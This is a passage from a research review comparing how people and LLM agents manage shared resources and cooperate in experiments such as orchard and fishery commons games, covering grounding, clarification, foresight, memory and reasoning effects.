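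Agents did better when the prompt told them directly what they needed to know. In another condition, one of the three players was selfish, and all three were told who it was. The other two aimed 86 percent of their attacks at that player, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The selfish player was always identified, so it is unclear how well the agents would have recognized it from its behavior alone.

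Mosquera and colleagues also had two agents play against two greedy bots, but it is unclear which pair took more last apples, because the answer is the agents in the paper's text and the bots in the chart's caption.

### What people and agents talked about

In the 2025 experiment, people recorded ten-second voice messages while they played. They pressed one of six keys to mark each message as information, a question, their own strategy, a proposal for the group, an agreement, or a comment on an agreement. The agents used the same six types and could write up to 50 words at every time step.

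People and agents both used their messages mostly to share information, people more so than agents. People asked more questions, while agents used more of their messages to describe their own plans. Proposals and agreements were rare in both groups.

Questions make up a larger share of people's messages, which fits the idea that people are better at conversational grounding, but shares don't show which group asked more questions. If 20 percent of 50 human messages and 5 percent of 500 agent messages were questions, people would have asked 10 questions and agents 25. The six message types also don't include confirmations or repairs. "No, I meant the other tree" would probably count as information, so the analysis misses much of conversational grounding.

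The resilience scores are stronger evidence, and they count against this explanation. People who couldn't exchange messages still scored higher than agents who could. Poor conversation may have limited how much the agents gained from talking, but it can't be the main reason people did better.

### Spanish speech and English text

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also claim that people's and agents' messages differ in meaning. They used a multilingual model to convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted the embeddings so that similar messages appeared close together. The human messages formed a tight cluster that did not overlap with the wide cloud of agent messages. They infer that people and agents rely on fundamentally different semantic structures.

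But the people spoke Spanish and the agents wrote English. Multilingual embeddings often fail to put translations of the same sentence close together, as they are supposed to. *LAReQA* (2020) found that embeddings could cluster mainly by language, so that a wrong answer in the same language as the question ranked above a right answer in another. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024), sentence embeddings that were sorted automatically tended to group by language until the researchers removed the language signal.

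Neither result comes from the model used for the orchard messages, so language may not explain the whole separation. But the plot also compares brief speech with writing, and people who are busy steering a player will naturally use short, similar phrases. That could explain the tight cluster even if people and agents understand the orchard the same way.

As it stands, the plot is not evidence of a difference in meaning. A simple check would be to translate all the messages into both languages and plot them again. If the Spanish and English versions of the same messages formed two separate clusters, the model would be detecting language. Researchers could also subtract the language signal before plotting, using a technique that *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021) had already described.

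### How often LLMs ask, confirm and repair

Ordinary conversations provide better measurements of grounding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of people using LLM assistants and compared them with conversations in which a person played the assistant.

| Behaviour | LLM as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% of turns | 2% of turns |
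| User asks for clarification | 6% of turns | 3% of turns |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% of turns | 3% of turns |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% of turns | 5% of turns |
| User follow-up questions for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that people ask for clarification three times as often as LLMs. But that figure compares human users with LLM assistants, and human assistants asked no more often than LLMs did. The other rows are better evidence of a gap, since users had to correct LLMs far more often than they corrected human assistants, and LLMs rarely asked follow-up questions. Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks, because people brought all kinds of requests to the LLMs, while the human assistants worked on a narrower set.

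LLMs can ask clarifying questions when something prompts them to, but they often don't ask when a request calls for it. Shaikh and colleagues built a test from 1,740 real requests, some of which were too vague to answer well without a question. The models they evaluated, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, responded appropriately to 96 percent of the requests that needed no question, but to only 2 percent of those that called for a clarifying or follow-up question.

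The researchers had chosen these requests using models trained to predict which ones would cause trouble. They also used such predictions to decide when to add an instruction to ask. This raised the overall accuracy of a small Llama model to 54 percent, compared with an average of 23 percent for the unaided models. The small model could evidently ask questions, but it needed help to ask them at the right time. A habit of answering immediately, learned in training, explains this better than an inability to ask.

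However, asking more is not always better. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out of 16. The pairs did this four times with the same baskets, in a new order each time, so they could reuse descriptions that had worked. The AI player was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

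| Director and matcher | Pairs | Correct in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points |

Human pairs settled on short names such as "scary rodent" and needed fewer words with each round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents started out more accurate but used about three times as many words, and they never became briefer. Their matchers repeated whole descriptions back and asked for confirmation whether or not there was any doubt, yet sometimes still picked the wrong basket. People with a GPT-5.2 director sometimes tried asking questions and then gave up.

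Some of the decline occurred because GPT-5.2 directors lost track of the task, not because of the conversation. In later rounds, they sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Reasoning may help with that. When Zeng and colleagues switched it on, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents got 92 to 100 percent right in the last round, compared with 77 percent without it. But the researchers ran each setting only once or twice, and even with reasoning, the agents didn't shorten their descriptions.

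Counting the questions or confirmations that agents in a commons exchange won't show whether they understand each other. An agent can confirm that everyone will leave tree 6 alone and then eat from it because it has confused the coordinates. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a related concern that answering a model's clarifying questions may make people feel understood, and therefore less likely to check its answer for errors.

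### Is the model or the interface at fault?

The information given to LLM agents in text can greatly affect how well they coordinate. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of LLM agents in a survival game where some tasks require two or more players. A Gemma model earned 0.7 percent of the possible coordination reward when it received only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8 percent when the text also explained the coordination rules and pointed out which objects needed teamwork.

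Seeing the state of a task also helps when one partner is a person. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people each solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner gave instructions and the other placed the pieces. Pairs made fewer errors when the instructor could see the work in progress. The person was the instructor in half of those pairs, so the benefit doesn't come only from giving the model a better view.

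But models that read the same text can behave very differently. On the hardest setting of Tessera and colleagues' game, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 earned similar shares of the possible reward on ordinary tasks (13.8 and 11.8 percent), but on coordination tasks Gemini earned 17.5 percent and GPT-5.4 only 4.2 percent. A misleading description also can't explain failures where the state is a single number. The agents in the energy commons could read the exact level of their reserve and still nearly emptied it.

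Swapping the interfaces tests this more directly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about choosing which potions to learn to brew. People used a website and the models used text. People explored gradually and differently from one another, while most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 use a copy of the website, and the conclusions stayed the same.

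Fewer studies do the reverse and give people the text-only setting that models get. *RuleSmith* (2026) had three of its own authors play a two-player strategy game through a text interface, with only the rulebook as instructions. They won 55 of 60 games against a model with 2 billion parameters and 48 of 60 against one with 8 billion. The text interface evidently didn't prevent people from playing well, but the models were very small, the players knew the project, and the game rewarded winning rather than cooperation.

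Three members of Tessera's research team also played the team's survival game together. On the hardest setting, they earned 22.1 percent of the total reward, compared with 15.4 percent for the best model, and used only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. But they saw a map as well as the information in the agents' text, so the result doesn't show how well people would play from the text alone.

These experiments make it unlikely that text interfaces explain most differences between people and LLMs. The orchard could still be an exception, because agents could kill a tree just by not knowing that the apple they pick is its last. Researchers could test this by having new groups of people play from the agents' text, with the same wording of the rules and enough time to read. If these people also emptied the orchard, the problem would be the interface, but if they kept the trees alive, the text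 would contain enough information and the problem would be how GPT-4 used it.

Grounding can also be tested without human participants. Before each move, the program could ask the agent how many apples are left on the nearest tree and what will happen if it takes one. Wrong answers would suggest poor environmental grounding. If the agent correctly answers that one apple is left and that taking it will kill the tree, but takes it anyway, it has some other problem.

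## Weaker reflection and learning as an explanation

The third proposed explanation is that people learn from past crises and foresee what will happen if they take too much, while LLM agents do not. An agent that repeats its mistakes or fails to think ahead can ruin the orchard even if it understands how the orchard works. Researchers have mostly tested learning and foresight separately.

People showed their clearest learning advantage over models in Group Binary Search, where they needed fewer rounds with practice while no model clearly improved. But players in that game could not gain at the group's expense, so the result doesn't show that better learning would keep a shared resource from collapsing.

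### Twenty questions after every game

The GPT-4 agents in the orchard were set up to learn from experience. Like the people, they played the nine scenarios in order. After each one, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues had every agent answer 20 questions, ten that were the same each time and ten that the program generated from the agent's log of that game. The program then filtered the answers for lessons that might be useful in the remaining scenarios and stored them in a memory bank. By the start of the ninth scenario, each agent had answered 160 questions about its own play.

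Agents that could not exchange messages still scored sharply lower as the scenarios got harder. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues conclude that the agents did not use their experience to cope with worse shocks.

This is weak evidence, because difficulty rose along with experience. Suppose the lessons add 0.05 to a group's score with each new game, but the harsher shocks subtract 0.08. A group that starts at 0.80 would fall to 0.56 after eight more games, which looks like a failure to learn, but without the lessons it would have fallen to 0.16. Every group of agents used the routine, so we can't tell how much it helped. Switching it off for half the groups would have allowed a comparison.

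The evidence that people learned is also indirect. Their scores stayed high as the shocks got worse, which is consistent with learning. But people knew the rule about last apples before the first game, so a group that left those apples unpicked from the start could have scored well throughout without learning anything new.

Researchers could test whether the agents lacked the right lesson by putting the rule "never take a tree's last apple" in their memory banks before the first game. If the trees then survived, the missing lesson had been the problem. If the agents still took the last apples, better lessons would not be enough.

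### What if everyone did this?

GovSim tests foresight more directly. Piatti and colleagues suspected that many groups emptied the lake because the models did not work out the long-term effects of their catches. They tried a remedy from moral philosophy called universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone did it. In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they told the agent that the fish population would shrink if everyone caught more than F tons, where F was the current sustainable limit.

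The limit follows from the rules of the fishery. If the lake holds S tons and five agents each catch c tons, the remaining fish double, so next month's stock is

2 × (S − 5c), up to a maximum of 100

The stock does not shrink if 2 × (S − 5c) ≥ S, which means c ≤ S/10, or 10 tons each when the lake is full.

Even slight overfishing depletes the lake quickly. If each agent catches 12 tons from a full lake, the remaining 40 tons grow to 80. If each catches 12 tons again, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40. In the third month, there are not enough fish for everyone to catch 12 tons. An agent has to foresee this in the first month, when 12 tons still looks harmless.

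Across the models and the three versions of the game, the added sentence increased survival by an average of 4 months out of 12 and each agent's total catch by an average of 29 units. These averages exclude two combinations of model and game version that survived all 12 months without it. The effect varied widely, as these average survival times in months show.

| Model | Fishery, without → with | Pasture, without → with | Pollution, without → with |
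|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

Curvo and colleagues confirmed the effect in the fishery with three runs per model. The sentence extended survival by 10 months for both Llama 3 models, about 6 for Mistral 7B, and 11 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. It did not help the two Llama 2 models, and the strongest models survived all 12 months without it.

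However, the sentence gives agents the answer as well as encouraging foresight. An agent can preserve the lake by copying F, without thinking about the future or about anyone else. The results of Curvo and colleagues suggest that some agents did this. GPT-4o-mini normally emptied the lake in the first month, but when given the sentence, each agent earned 120 tons in every run, or exactly 10 tons a month.

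GPT-4o seems to have used F as a target too. Its groups already preserved the lake without the sentence, but adding it raised each agent's total catch from 71.3 to 115.9 tons. Learning that the limit is 10 tons would lead an agent to catch more fish, whereas thinking about the consequences for others normally would not.

Asking the agents what would happen if everyone did the same, without stating the limit, would separate the two effects. Some evidence suggests that foresight helps without such a hint. Borah cites a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a commons better than short-sighted ones.

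Keeping to F also doesn't fully restore the lake after a shock. If half the fish die, F drops to 5 tons, and agents who keep to it leave the lake half full for the rest of the game, with a yield of 25 tons a month instead of 50. A resilient group has to work out that a month without fishing increases its total catch, and the sentence doesn't include this.

### Calculating the limit and keeping to it

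Piatti and colleagues also tested the models' skills outside the game, using four types of questions with 150 questions each. The models had to predict next month's stock, calculate the sustainable limit when told that everyone catches the same amount, calculate it without being told this, and decide how much to catch.

Piatti and colleagues call the third skill forming beliefs about other agents, and they report a correlation of 0.83 between it and survival time. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an R² of 0.82, which would mean a correlation of about 0.91. Either correlation is high, but the skill's name is misleading. They test it by asking how much each fisherman can catch without shrinking the stock, which a model can answer by assuming equal shares. It doesn't need to predict what any particular partner will do.

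The correlation is also weak evidence about causes. All four skills were strongly related to survival, with R² values from 0.69 to 0.92, as one would expect if stronger models are better at everything.

In GovSim runs by Yuan and colleagues, agents prompted to predict one another achieved a total gain of 207, compared with 400 for agents prompted to work out a shared plan, which is a further reason for caution.

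The results for individual models are more revealing than the correlations. They show each model's share of correct answers in the fishery and its survival in the game itself.

| Model | Predicts next month's stock | Calculates the limit, equal catches stated | Calculates the limit, equal catches not stated | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 100% | 53% | 12.0 |
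| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 71% | 35% | 9.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 100% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 1.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku apparently did not know the limit, which explains why a sentence stating it helped so much. Llama 3 70B could calculate the limit, but almost never chose a catch within it. It may have lacked foresight, doing the calculation only when a question called for it. Or it may have expected the other four agents to empty the lake. Leaving fish for next month would then earn it nothing, so exceeding the limit would be a selfish player's best response.

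### Knowing what to do and not doing it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a game without other players, so distrust can't explain it. A model could press one of several buttons at each of 50 steps. Each button gave a different average reward, which the model could learn only by pressing that button. Pressing the best button so far is safe, but an untried one may be better.

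A standard algorithm solves this by giving each button a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it. The player first presses any untried buttons, because nothing is known about them, and then always presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose. Its reasoning identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But when its reasoning was correct, it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent).

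"Greedy" here means sticking with a familiar option, not taking more than one's share, so the experiment doesn't show that models knowingly exploit others. It does show that a model can reason correctly in writing and then not act on that reasoning. This may also be why some agents in the collective-risk dilemma answered questions about payoffs correctly without changing their contributions.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two smaller versions, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and the training reinforced the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. After training, both versions came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from about 50 to 70 percent. In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved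 at random, the 2B model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their main results don't measure this directly. They measured the gap in the untrained 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. The trained models may have followed their own reasoning more closely, reasoned better, or just become more willing to try new buttons. Measuring the gap in the same model before and after training would settle this.

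### Longer memories can reduce cooperation

In simple repeated games, showing agents more of the past often makes them cooperate less, although it should help if they fail because they learn too little from it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play four social dilemmas with copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds appeared in the prompt, from none to 80.

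Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more. These are the cooperation rates of four of the models in the public goods game.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
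| Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 74.9% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |

Agents can reward cooperation when their history is short, but a longer history also shows them old defections. To test whether the history's content mattered, and not just the prompt's length, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This rules out prompt length as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the agents reasoned badly, because any conditional cooperator would cooperate more after 78 rounds of apparent cooperation.

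Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 percent in a trust game it was not trained on. They interpret this as evidence that foresight protects cooperation. However, 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have just learned to cooperate whatever happens. Playing it against a partner that always defects would distinguish the two explanations.

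The effect of memory can also depend on the personality an agent is assigned. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents moved around a map and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They cooperated 90 percent of the time with no memory, 26 percent with one remembered encounter per opponent and 8 percent with three. These agents had random personality scores, including one for neuroticism, and had to explain their choices in terms of personality and past encounters. Without assigned personalities, agents mostly kept cooperating.

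Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which an excessively long memory also reduced cooperation among people. They suggest that people normally avoid this by remembering only the gist of past events, which makes it easier to forgive.

Memory would not necessarily hurt in an orchard. The agents in both experiments saw raw records of who had cooperated and did not first turn them into lessons. An orchard player can also learn facts unrelated to grudges, such as how quickly a nearly empty tree recovers. But these experiments make it unlikely that storing more experience alone would close the gap with people.

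### More reasoning can mean less giving

Reflection can also mean reconsidering a decision before acting on it, and this sometimes makes models more selfish. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. The game doubled all contributions and split the total equally among the players, so a player got back half of each point they gave. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of trials when it answered at once, but in 33 percent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Having it reconsider its first choice cut cooperation by 57.7 percent.

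The reasoning was correct for a selfish player, who should give nothing in a single round, but it was not neutral. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step, right after a comparison of the outcomes, was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Such a step pushes the final decision toward defection.

Models built to reason at length also gave less than their ordinary counterparts, though by varying amounts. In the same game, o1 cooperated in 20 of 100 trials, compared with 96 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 93 trials with extended thinking and 99 without it, so more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation much.

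Li and Shirado then had groups play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. The o1 groups cooperated only about 20 percent of the time throughout, so seeing the poor results did not lead them to cooperate more. But the agents were told only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave them little reason to invest in later rounds.

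Thinking ahead helps most when it shows the agent that cooperating is in its own interest, as it can be in a commons. This may be why extended reasoning reduced overfishing in Rehm's shrinking lake.

Even then, an agent may reason about the past instead of the future. In Liu and colleagues' repeated games, agents often sustained cooperation better when they did not write out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 percent of the time without written reasoning and 6.9 percent with it. Liu and colleagues selected the game with the largest drop for each model, so the typical effect is smaller. They suggest that agents used the extra space to list past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify.

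People, too, may learn to cooperate without careful reasoning. *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments* (2015) found that, among people living in a non-cooperative setting, those who had played such games before cooperated more than newcomers, but only when they had to decide quickly. Encouraging intuition or reflection made no difference among newcomers. The study's explanation is that people learn to cooperate through experience and then do so intuitively. If the orchard players learned this way, sparing the last apple may have become a habit over nine games. An agent that answers written questions after each game may not acquire the same habit.
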